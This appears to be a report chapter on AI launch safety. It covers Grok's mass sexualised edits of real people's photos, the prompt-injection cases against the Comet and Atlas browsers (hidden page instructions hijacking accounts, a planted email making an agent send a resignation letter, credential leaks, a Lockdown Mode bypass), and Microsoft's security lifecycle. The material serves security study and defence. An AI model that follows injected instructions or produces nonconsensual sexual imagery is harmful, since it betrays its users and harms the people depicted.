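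X's safety teams repeatedly raised the danger in meetings and messages, two people told the Post. But the safety teams found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. The problem was also public by June, when a post on X about Grok's edits of women's photos drew more than 27 million views.

xAI's own AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. That figure needs some care. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, and a small group of senior leaders had other responsibilities for safety. So it shows how little xAI spent on safety in general, and doesn't tell us how many people worked on image abuse. Three of the senior leaders announced that they were leaving in early December, the month of the launch.

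### The scale of the abuse

Users typically replied to someone else's photo with a short request, and Grok posted the altered picture publicly on X. Three organisations estimated how often this produced sexual images. One was the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* describes its sampling. Another was The New York Times, which published *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

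| Who estimated | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Collected 20,000 of Grok's images from X | 53% showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked under 18, not all of them in minimal attire |
| The New York Times | Nine days around the new year | Reviewed Grok's posts, more than 4.4 million images in all | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
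| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Classified a sample of 20,000 images with AI help and scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or 3 million, were sexualised images of adults or children |

The two larger estimates differ partly because the newspaper counted only images of women and aimed to be cautious. Dodds points out in *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* that CCDH is a longtime critic of Musk. But even the newspaper's lower figure amounts to about 200,000 images a day.

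CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images sexualised children. This estimate is much less certain because it is based on 101 images in the sample. If the sample was random and every image was correctly classified, sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

These counts don't show how many of the people pictured had consented. CCDH did not look at the original photos or the requests, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. AI Forensics did collect requests, and found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to other people's posts. Few of those people are likely to have consented.

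The editing feature made an existing abuse easier. CCDH dates the feature's launch to 29 December, but about half the images in a sample that began on 25 December were already of this kind.

### Restrictions, replies and a rise in the rankings

X and the authorities then moved quickly:

- On 3 January Musk said that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.
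- On 5 January Ofcom, the British regulator for online safety, contacted X and gave it four days to explain itself.
- On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers.
- On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.
- On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.
- On 26 January the European Commission opened its own investigation.

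AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The subscription rule could account for some of the drop, since paying users may ask for different things, but the drop suggests that a partial block was possible within about two weeks.

The restrictions left gaps. X applied the January block only where such images are illegal, and the Post found that Americans could still make them in the separate Grok app. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Reuters found that Grok would make sexualised images even when the user said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal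 hate content* (2026). Older images also stayed up, and 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

Musk, X and xAI did not answer the Post's detailed questions. In public, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement is compatible with CCDH's estimate, which covers sexualised images of children whether or not the child was naked. He also said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, and that the company would then fix the bug immediately. That is hard to reconcile with AI Forensics' finding that simple, direct requests were enough and users had no safeguard to get around.

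Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, and the app climbed into the top ten free apps in Apple's store. Musk celebrated the rankings on X. The figures show that the launch didn't bring the immediate commercial punishment that might have deterred another like it. They don't show how many people came for the image editing, because xAI was also promoting a new model and the scandal brought publicity. The launch may still cost the company money later. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, has since bought xAI, and it estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460m in the papers for its stock-market listing, Clubic reported.

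### The legal duty to assess risk before a launch

Two laws already in force required X to assess the risks of a major new function, including the risk of abuse, before releasing it.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, including X, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to children. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce the risks they find. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announces an investigation into whether X wrote a risk assessment report on Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission before deploying them.

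Britain's Online Safety Act similarly requires a platform to assess the risk that people in the UK will encounter illegal content on it, and to update that assessment before any significant change to the service, as Ofcom (2026) explained when it opened its case. A separate duty covers risks to children. Both duties were in force by the end of July 2025, five months before the launch.

These assessments resemble threat modelling, except that they are legally required, and they share its main weakness, which is that the company decides what to include. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports under the EU law mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk, although X had been building the chatbot into its site since 2024.

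In the reports, X did name generative AI as a significant source of risk, as AI Forensics noted, and listed controls such as labels for synthetic media and a system that compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. These controls make sense for a site whose users post pictures they made elsewhere, but they are poorly suited to pictures made by the site's own chatbot. A newly edited photo has no match in a database of known images, and one of the Post's sources said that X's filters could not handle the new wave of AI-generated nudity.

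X took a similarly narrow view of protecting children. Vergnolle found that it focused mostly on checking minors' ages and controlling their access to the site. An edited photo can harm a child who has never opened an account. One report acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but concluded that X's controls were managing the risk, and classed the material's spread as a "low risk item".

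X could argue that Grok belongs to a different service with its own provider. Vergnolle answers that Grok comes in three variants, each of which is either part of X's service or a related system that the assessment should have covered. This seems right for the account that replies to people on X, since X's users see its pictures in the same feed as other posts. But neither the Commission nor a court has yet ruled on Vergnolle's argument. X may also have written a special report on Grok that outsiders haven't seen.

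A regulator may not notice such a gap until the harm is public. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs in October that before its investigation the regulator had not known what Grok did with nudification, and that "it just appeared" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026).

### Where the investigations stand

No regulator has yet found that X broke the law over Grok's images. Ofcom's case is still open. In October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and stopped investigating X's duties to protect children, without deciding whether X had breached them, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that accounts without a verified age could reach some pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If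 Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X failed in its duties on illegal content, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can reply before any final decision. The maximum fine is £18m or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom planned another update before the end of 2026.

This case largely does not cover the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users share content with one another, searches the web or can produce pornography, and the main duty for chatbots that qualify only because they can produce pornography is to check ages. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone service. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, began investigating both X and xAI that month, including whether they built in adequate safeguards.

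The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. When opening it, the Commission said that the risks "seem to have materialised", which is a reason to investigate, not a finding. The €120m fine it imposed on X in late 2025 is unrelated to Grok. It concerned other breaches, including X's blue checkmarks, and X is contesting it in court with the US government's support, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*.

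A decision on Grok may be far off. The Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached a preliminary view on 3 December 2026 that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. At the same pace, X would receive a preliminary view on Grok in the second half of 2028.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, as well as those that produce child sexual abuse material. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the Act already prohibited eight other practices, and the new ban carries the same maximum fines.

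The ban covers more than websites built to make such material. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), a company may not put an AI system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making it, such as abuse detection. The maker of a general image editor therefore has to plan for this kind of abuse, even if it overlooks others. Because the rule applies to the AI system itself, a company can't avoid it by treating the chatbot and the social network as separate services.

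The ban may still not cover much of what users made with Grok. It applies to images of a person's "intimate parts" or of sexually explicit activity, but the pictures AI Forensics counted showed people in minimal attire, which includes bikinis. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws limited to sexually explicit images would miss much of the harm.

Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than enforcing the old ones, and early enforcement was unimpressive. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. But one day is too short to judge a law, and a large company with offices and revenue in Europe has more to lose than an anonymous website.

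### Neglect or a product choice

Vergnolle concludes that xAI chose to remove Grok's safeguards or not to build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The evidence supports part of this. The waiver, the changed labelling rules and the launch of Spicy Mode make it plain that xAI chose to offer sexual content.

But a company can decide to sell sexual images of invented adults and still block edits of real people. Musk described the American policy in roughly those terms when he said that Grok would allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans". No published document shows anyone at xAI deciding that users should be able to undress a stranger. Neglect is a plausible explanation for the failure to block such edits. The safety staff at X didn't know whom to call, and the people at xAI who might have answered were few or leaving.

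Neglect becomes a less convincing explanation as the year goes on. By June, millions of people had seen a post about the abuse, and at least one person working on the image generator had watched Grok comply with most such requests for months. The companies then gave every account on X the editing tools. When the scandal broke, X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Whatever the managers knew in the spring, by 9 January they were choosing to keep the tool running for some users while they worked on a block.

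The case probably falls between an overruled warning and an accepted risk. The Post's account comes mainly from former employees, who may remember their warnings as clearer than they were, and it doesn't include the managers' replies. Those replies may still come out, because Ofcom has sent X legally binding demands for information and the Commission has ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026.

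### What a written abuse case would have added

An abuse-case analysis would have told managers more than the warning X's staff had already given. The warning, at least as the Post reports it, only named a kind of image that the tools might produce, while an abuse case would describe how somebody gets one. For example, a man sees a photo that a colleague has posted and replies with a one-line request to undress her. The result appears in public under his reply, where people who know her can find it.

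Written out this way, the case suggests several controls. The developers could have made Grok refuse to remove or shrink a real person's clothing, stopped users from editing photos that other people had posted, or kept each edited picture private until the user chose to share it. Keeping edits private would not have stopped Grok from making the image, but the image would not have been published automatically.

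Developers can also test an abuse case, and this one would have needed very little testing. If Grok complied with 90% of such requests, a tester would have had a 90% chance of exposing the problem in one attempt and a 99% chance in two, whereas the false refund story at the shoe shop needed about 150 attempts. Developers miss some problems because they lack skill at attacking systems, but that can hardly explain this launch.

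Images of children are harder to test for. In Britain it is a crime to possess an intimate image of a child, even one generated by AI, so a company can't try the request and look at the result. Testers could use photos of consenting adults and check separately that the system blocks requests involving children before it produces anything.

A measured compliance rate would have been harder to dismiss than a general concern, as OpenAI's decisions in 2025 and 2026 suggest. A proper threat model would also have listed the person responsible for each control, so X's staff might not have had to search for the right team at xAI. And it would have supplied most of the material for the risk assessments that the two laws required.

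None of this would have obliged a manager to delay the launch. A company that wants the users a feature will bring can write down the abuse case, test it, and launch anyway. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports the European Commission's preliminary view that, in the scam-advertising case, Meta had identified the risk and the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports.

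## AI browsers released with a known weakness

Grok's weakness was easy to find and at least partly fixable, but AI browsers are open to prompt injection, which testers can find and nobody knows how to remove. These are web browsers with a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Perplexity, an AI search company, released one called Comet in 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas that October. OpenAI had attacked its own product before the launch, knew it was still open to prompt injection and said so publicly. More testing alone therefore probably wouldn't have made these products safe.

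### Why a logged-in agent is exposed

In an ordinary browser, a rule called the same-origin policy keeps websites apart. If a woman has her bank open in one tab and a forum in another, code on the forum's page can't read the bank's page. The rule doesn't restrain an AI agent, because the agent acts as the user and she is allowed to visit both sites. Chaikin and Sahib point out in *Agentic Browser Security* that an instruction in a forum comment could therefore send the agent to her email or her bank. The attacker doesn't need her password or a flaw in the bank's website.

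Databases used to have a similar problem. When a visitor types into a shop's search box, the shop's program puts those words into a command for the database. If the program is badly written, a visitor can type something that the database runs as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, after SQL, the language the commands are written in. Programmers prevent it by sending the database a command with a gap in it and sending the visitor's words separately to fill the gap. The database treats those words as text to look up, even if they look like a command.

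In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The article explains why this remedy isn't available for a language model. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, so a developer has no separate place to put the stranger's words. Developers can mark that text as data or train the model to give their own instructions priority. Both make the model more likely to ignore an attacker, but neither guarantees it.

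Even a perfect label for strangers' text wouldn't determine what the agent should do with it, because people want agents to act on some of what they read, whereas a shop never wants its database to run commands typed into a search box. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent asked to summarize the document should describe that request without acting on it, but an agent told to carry out the document's instructions should send the report.

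### Comet's repeated fixes

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own agent when it examined Comet. Brave stood to gain from a competitor's embarrassment, but Perplexity acknowledged the first weakness. When a user asked Comet to summarize a web page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating that text from the user's request. In the researchers' demonstration, the user asked only for a summary, but a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment let an outsider take over the user's Perplexity account.

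Chaikin and Sahib gave the dates of the first exchange, and Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, gave those of the second:

- On 25 July 2025 Brave reported the weakness to Perplexity.
- On 27 July Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix.
- On 28 July Brave found the fix incomplete.
- On 13 August another test suggested that the weakness was gone.
- On 20 August Brave published its findings. It later added that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and that it had reported the problem again.
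- On 1 October Brave reported a second weakness, which involved barely visible text in screenshots.
- On 21 October it published that one too.

Perplexity's first response was quick. Brave's timeline for the second weakness lists no reply or fix, and Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, could not tell from it whether Perplexity had acted (Willison, 2025).

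A later case looks worse for Perplexity. In June 2026 the security company LayerX described how malicious pages could trick AI browsers, including Comet and Atlas, into leaking login credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). LayerX had reported the problem to the makers of six products between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed Atlas, but Perplexity closed the report without acting (文少, 2026, *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*). Anthropic tried to fix its Claude extension for Chrome, but LayerX found that the fix didn't work. This is LayerX's account, and Perplexity may have had a reason for closing the report.

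An adversarial tester would probably have found Comet's first weakness before launch. Security researchers had been discussing prompt injection since 2022, and hiding an instruction in a page is one of the first things they try. Perplexity may have run this test and released the browser anyway. But testing earlier would mainly have let the company start sooner on a series of incomplete fixes.

Redesigning the summary function would have achieved more. Chaikin and Sahib asked why a browser needs to be able to open a user's email when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion. If the summary function had been unable to visit other sites, the hidden instruction could have spoiled the summary but not taken over an account.

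### What OpenAI knew when it launched Atlas

OpenAI released its Atlas browser worldwide on Apple computers on 21 October 2025, the same day Brave published the second Comet weakness. The browser's agent was a preview for paying customers. In its launch announcement, OpenAI invited new users to import their saved passwords and browsing history.

The next day OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described the defences in a post on X. Willison (2025) quotes the post and answers it point by point in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Stuckey said OpenAI had done "extensive red-teaming", trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added systems to detect attacks. He also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". Users could choose a logged-out mode that kept the agent out of their accounts, and he recommended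 it for any task that didn't need them. He said a "Watch Mode" would pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user moved to another tab. Willison tried this on GitHub and on a banking site, and the agent kept working after he switched to another application.

By 23 October several people had posted successful injections against Atlas, Fortune (2025) reported.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a more powerful way of testing. The company had trained a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent against it and returns a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacking model uses this record to revise the injection and tries again, for several rounds. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so they learn less from each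 failed attempt.

The automated attacker found strategies that neither OpenAI's human red team nor outside researchers had reported. In one case, an email planted in a user's inbox made the agent send a resignation letter to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users. In the same post, it said that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams.

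More testing did find more problems, and OpenAI fixed some of them. But a spokesperson wouldn't say whether the Atlas update had measurably reduced successful injections, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Without a figure from OpenAI, nobody outside the company can estimate d, the share of the risk that a test would remove in the earlier inequality.

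A defense that blocks most attacks can also be inadequate. Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying or target many agents at once. If 10,000 agents read a page containing a malicious instruction and 99% ignore it, about 100 will still follow it.

### Limiting what the agent can do

David C advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into using its special privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but for a language model he advises them to ask what an attacker could do after taking control of it, and to use ordinary code to keep that to a minimum.

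David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an email can't make payments from the recipient's bank account, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to either. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

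The NCSC's rule would make an AI browser much less useful. Nearly every web page comes from a stranger, so the agent would lose access to the user's accounts as soon as it read one. OpenAI's logged-out mode comes close to applying the rule, but users have to choose it. The IBM developers similarly said that limiting an agent's tools made it less valuable.

Research published in 2026 gives little reason to rely on filters and training instead. Chang and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, examined nine benchmarks that developers use to test resistance to prompt injection. They classified attacks along nine dimensions, such as whether the user can see the instruction and whether it takes effect only under some condition. Most of the benchmarks covered a small part of the range, and even together they left 13% of the pairwise combinations untested. Some of the variants the researchers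 generated from 40 existing test cases succeeded where the originals had failed. A low attack success rate on one benchmark may therefore only reflect the benchmark's narrow coverage.

Products differ, however, in how well they resist prompt injection. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compared seven tools that use AI to help programmers. Claude Desktop had strong safeguards, while the code editor Cursor was highly susceptible to several attacks. These tools are not browsers, but the comparison suggests that a company can reduce the risk considerably even though it can't eliminate it.

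OpenAI has also moved towards limiting what its AI can do. In June 2026 it gave ChatGPT a Lockdown Mode, which turns off live browsing, the agent and a research function so that an injection has fewer ways to send data out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes how researchers got round the mode in November and OpenAI patched the hole. Limits therefore need adversarial testing too, and it may be more useful there because developers can permanently repair a gap in ordinary code.

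### The case for releasing anyway

If prompt injection may never be solved, a company that waits for a solution may never release its browser. People use email despite scams, and many would accept some risk for an agent that saves them hours.

Some problems also appear only when many people use a product. Criminals have little reason to study a browser that nobody has installed, and ordinary users make requests that testers don't think of. OpenAI says it can copy the tactics of real attackers and train its agent against them. It can also watch for attacks across all its users, so an attack on one user can help it protect the rest. Willison, who is sceptical of AI browsers in general, counted this as a real advantage.

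Competitors can also learn from a released product. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations when it released Atlas. Brave had developed its recommendations partly by attacking Comet, which it could do because Comet was already on the market. Sahib is describing the influence of his own work, but the dates are consistent with his account.

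However, the most impressive discovery in OpenAI's December account came from an automated attacker that worked in a simulator and didn't need public users. OpenAI could have run it for two more months before the launch. OpenAI could also have learned a good deal about how people use an agent without a worldwide release, by recruiting a few thousand volunteers who understood the risk and kept their bank accounts out of the agent's reach. It did limit the release somewhat by offering the agent only to paying customers, as a preview.

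### Users' choices and rivals' dates

The case for release is much weaker if users don't understand what they are accepting. Stuckey posted a candid warning on X, but not until the day after the launch. Willison complained that the launch announcement had mostly left the subject to a technical document about an earlier product. A new user who followed the setup instructions could import her passwords without seeing the warning or the document.

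OpenAI also advises users to use logged-in mode only on "very trusted sites", check each confirmation request and avoid vague instructions such as telling the agent to deal with their email. Willison called this an unfair burden for almost any user. Stuckey had compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s, which people learned to guard against. Willison replied that ordinary users never really learned, and that phones did better because they tightly restrict what software can do.

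An agent that leaks a user's inbox also leaks what her friends, patients or clients wrote to her, even though they didn't choose to use the agent.

It is harder to show that OpenAI timed Atlas's release in response to rivals. Comet was on the market at least three months before Atlas, and Brave was also working on an agent. OpenAI had shortened its tests of other products under pressure to launch, but no published document explains why it released Atlas in October. A manager there could have argued that waiting would protect nobody because customers would install Comet instead. The manager may have been right, given how the two companies handled LayerX's report. But every company in the market can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will delay its release.

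### When nothing goes wrong

In January 1986, engineers at the company that built the space shuttle's booster rockets warned that rubber seals could fail in cold weather. They advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Managers went ahead, and the shuttle Challenger exploded, killing all seven people aboard. Cold had damaged the seals on earlier flights, but those flights had returned safely, and people had come to accept the damage. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

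The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. Companies let unreliable models take important actions, usually without harm, and then relax their guard or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". He thinks this happens as temporary shortcuts gradually become normal, especially when companies are competing to be first.

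A year without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety from prompt injection than it was of the safety of the shuttle's seals, because attackers can change their behaviour. Suppose that agents obey one malicious instruction in 20 and that one web page in a million contains such an instruction. If agents read a million pages, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.05, so the company will probably see none. If criminals then put instructions on one page in 1,000, the same agents will suffer about 50 successful attacks per million pages, even though the software is no worse than before.

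Willison (2025) worried that nobody would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm that made headlines. He knew of no such case in December 2025. That is also some evidence against the critics, since the danger may be smaller than their demonstrations suggest.

OpenAI has repeatedly called the risk unsolved, and might argue that it therefore hasn't normalised it. Rehberger treats such warnings as a symptom of normalisation, since companies tell customers that an agent may compromise their computer and then sell it to them. One way to tell an accepted risk from a normalised one is whether the company decided in advance what would make it stop. OpenAI's December account doesn't give a rate of successful attacks, or an amount of harm, at which the company would restrict the agent.

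In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas on 9 August. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) attributes the closure to a plan to combine OpenAI's products, not to security. OpenAI moved its web-browsing agents into the ChatGPT desktop app, where they can still log into users' accounts.

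## Microsoft: a security mandate with measured effects, and the launch of Recall

OpenAI did not say in advance what would make it restrict its browser's agent. A company can partly remove such decisions from a product team by requiring security work on every product, even those the team believes are harmless. Microsoft did this in 2004 and published figures on what followed, so outsiders can look for an effect. In 2024 it announced Recall, a Windows feature that kept a searchable record of almost everything on the user's screen. Outside researchers soon showed how easily an intruder could copy that record.

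### The stand-down of 2002

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, emailed all staff that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". The Register printed the email with a sceptical introduction. Gates had praised a change to Outlook, the company's email program, that blocked viruses, and The Register replied that Microsoft had made this simple change only after years of public humiliation. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted the plan as Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance of success than the others because it came from the top of the company. In *Results, Not Resolutions* (Schneier on Security, 2002), Bruce Schneier and Adam Shostack explained how to judge Microsoft's progress on security, which they thought would be harder to measure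 than progress through a list of features.

Microsoft then planned to have 7,000 programmers halt development in February 2002 for security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a conference slide citing The New York Times. Lipner and Howard (2005), two of the company's security specialists, write in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* that teams in these "security pushes" modelled threats, reviewed code and attacked their own products, squeezing into a short period work that belonged throughout development. Windows Server 2003, the main product involved, had already reached testing by outside users. The pushes disrupted schedules, and Lipner and Howard thought they would have been much harder without support from top management.

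A manager who delays one product for security loses ground to colleagues who ship on time, but a company-wide halt removes that disadvantage. Microsoft could also tolerate the delay. In Anderson's account of software markets, speed is most valuable before a firm has won its market, and Microsoft had won its market with Windows long before 2002.

### Six stages of compulsory work

Microsoft turned the pushes into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which it launched in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. By March 2005 the company was making it compulsory for any software that would handle personal information, run in an organisation or connect to a network. That left out little beyond stand-alone products such as games for small children. Lipner and Howard describe six stages:

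1. Requirements. The product team asks a central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The adviser stays with the project until release and tells the team which security milestones it will have to meet.
2. Design. The team reduces the attack surface, meaning the parts of the program that an attacker can reach, for example by switching off features that few people need. It also builds a separate threat model for each component, with an estimate of how likely each kind of harm is.
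3. Implementation. Developers follow coding standards and run tools that scan the code for common errors. They review one another's code. They also use fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. The threat model tells them where to look hardest.
4. Verification. While outside users try a test version, the team holds a security push on the finished product, including old code carried over from earlier releases.
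5. Release. Two to six months before completion, the central security team conducts a Final Security Review. Its staff question the product team, check the product against flaws recently found in similar software, and re-examine bugs that the team first classed as security problems and later decided were harmless. For a major product they also try to break in.
6. Response. After release, the team fixes the flaws that outsiders report, and works out why the process missed them.

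Engineers also had to take security training every year. The process therefore repeated, at every stage and for every product, the request that made such a difference in the password experiments.

The final review is meant to show the product team and top management how well the software would withstand an attack, not simply to pass or fail it. If the reviewers find a pattern of flaws, the team is supposed to return to the stage that should have prevented them. Lipner and Howard do not explain who prevails if the reviewers object and a senior manager wants to launch. The process ensures that someone independent examines the software, which addresses the problem of skipped testing, but it offers less protection against managers overruling the reviewers' findings.

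The central team considered threat modelling the most valuable part of the SDL, and thought much less of attacking a finished product as a way to make it secure. If a break-in test just before release found many flaws, the team concluded that earlier stages had failed and that fixing only those flaws was the wrong response. The red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed also found design flaws when the design was already expensive to change. However, the central team was judging a process it ran itself, and controlled studies of threat modelling came later.

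Product teams often complained that the mandated security process was too centred on Windows, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022). Microsoft kept a single process but let the requirements vary by product.

### The fall in published flaws

Microsoft reported large improvements in its main products. For servers, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) gives the number of security bulletins, the notices that accompany fixes, and Microsoft later gave a count of vulnerabilities. For desktop Windows, the counts come from Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft. SC Magazine's *Microsoft Vista safer in first year than other operating systems* reports his count of the flaws Microsoft had fixed, and Computerworld's *Microsoft Vista most secure Windows* reports his count of all publicly known flaws.

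| Older and newer product | What Microsoft counted | Period after release | Older | Newer | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Security bulletins | One year | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Vulnerabilities | Two and a half years | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | Vulnerabilities fixed | One year | 65 | 36 | 45% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | All disclosed vulnerabilities | One year | 129 | 66 | 49% |

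The first two rows compare the same pair of products, and the improvement shrinks by a third when the unit and the period change. One bulletin can cover several flaws (Vista's 36 fixes came in 17 bulletins), so counting bulletins is a poor substitute for counting vulnerabilities. The XP figures are also slightly inconsistent. With 65 flaws fixed and 54 still open at the end of the year, the total should be 119, which would make Vista's improvement about 45%, not 49%.

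The share of known flaws that Microsoft had left unfixed hardly differed between XP (42%) and Vista (45%). The SDL seems to be associated with fewer flaws, but not with fixing a larger share of them.

When people suggested that Vista's record was a fluke, Howard answered in a Microsoft blog post that other products, such as the database SQL Server, showed the same effect. David Litchfield, a researcher at the security company NGS Software, compared SQL Server with Oracle's rival database. According to Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006), he also credited the SDL for SQL Server's very low flaw count and thought Oracle was repeating basic mistakes because it had no such process. However, he dated the low count from 2002, two years before the SDL became a formal requirement. If he was right about the date, the improvement began with the push or with something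 earlier.

### How far the counts can be trusted

In their 2005 paper, Lipner and Howard called conclusive claims about the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) "premature", but a few pages later they wrote that experience showed it was meeting its ultimate test. The first statement was better, for several reasons.

Chance is the easiest objection to dismiss. If flaws turned up independently and at the same rate in both products, a gap as wide as 65 to 36 would occur well under 1% of the time. The true probability is higher because flaws often cluster, since a researcher who finds one looks nearby for more.

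A bigger problem is that Microsoft chose what to count. A company's published total depends on what it calls a vulnerability, whether it lists flaws its own staff found, and how it groups them. Microsoft's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later* also promoted a measure called "patch events", the occasions when customers had to deal with new fixes. Microsoft had released XP's first-year bulletins on 26 days, but it later began to release fixes together once a month, which would have reduced patch events even if the number of flaws had stayed the same. Outside analysts quoted by Computerworld objected to this measure too, although one gave Microsoft an "A" for effort.

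Attackers and researchers may also have given the two systems different amounts of attention. A critic told SC Magazine that criminals had no reason to write malware for Vista because he knew of no business, military or federal organisation running it. That would matter a great deal for a count of infections but less for a count of flaws, because researchers can build a reputation by finding flaws in a heavily advertised new product. There were probably more such researchers in 2007 than in 2002, and their tools were better. If so, the raw comparison understates the SDL's effectiveness.

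Microsoft changed other things at the same time. Datamation's *Stakes are high for Vista security* reports that Vista's code was largely rewritten, and a rewrite can remove old flaws or add new ones whatever process the developers follow. Lipner and Howard avoid this problem in two of their comparisons, where most of the code stayed the same. They counted bulletins for SQL Server 2000 and the email server Exchange 2000 over equal periods before and after an update that followed a security push, and reported significant improvements in both products. But researchers tend to find a product's easiest flaws first, so the count might have fallen over time anyway.

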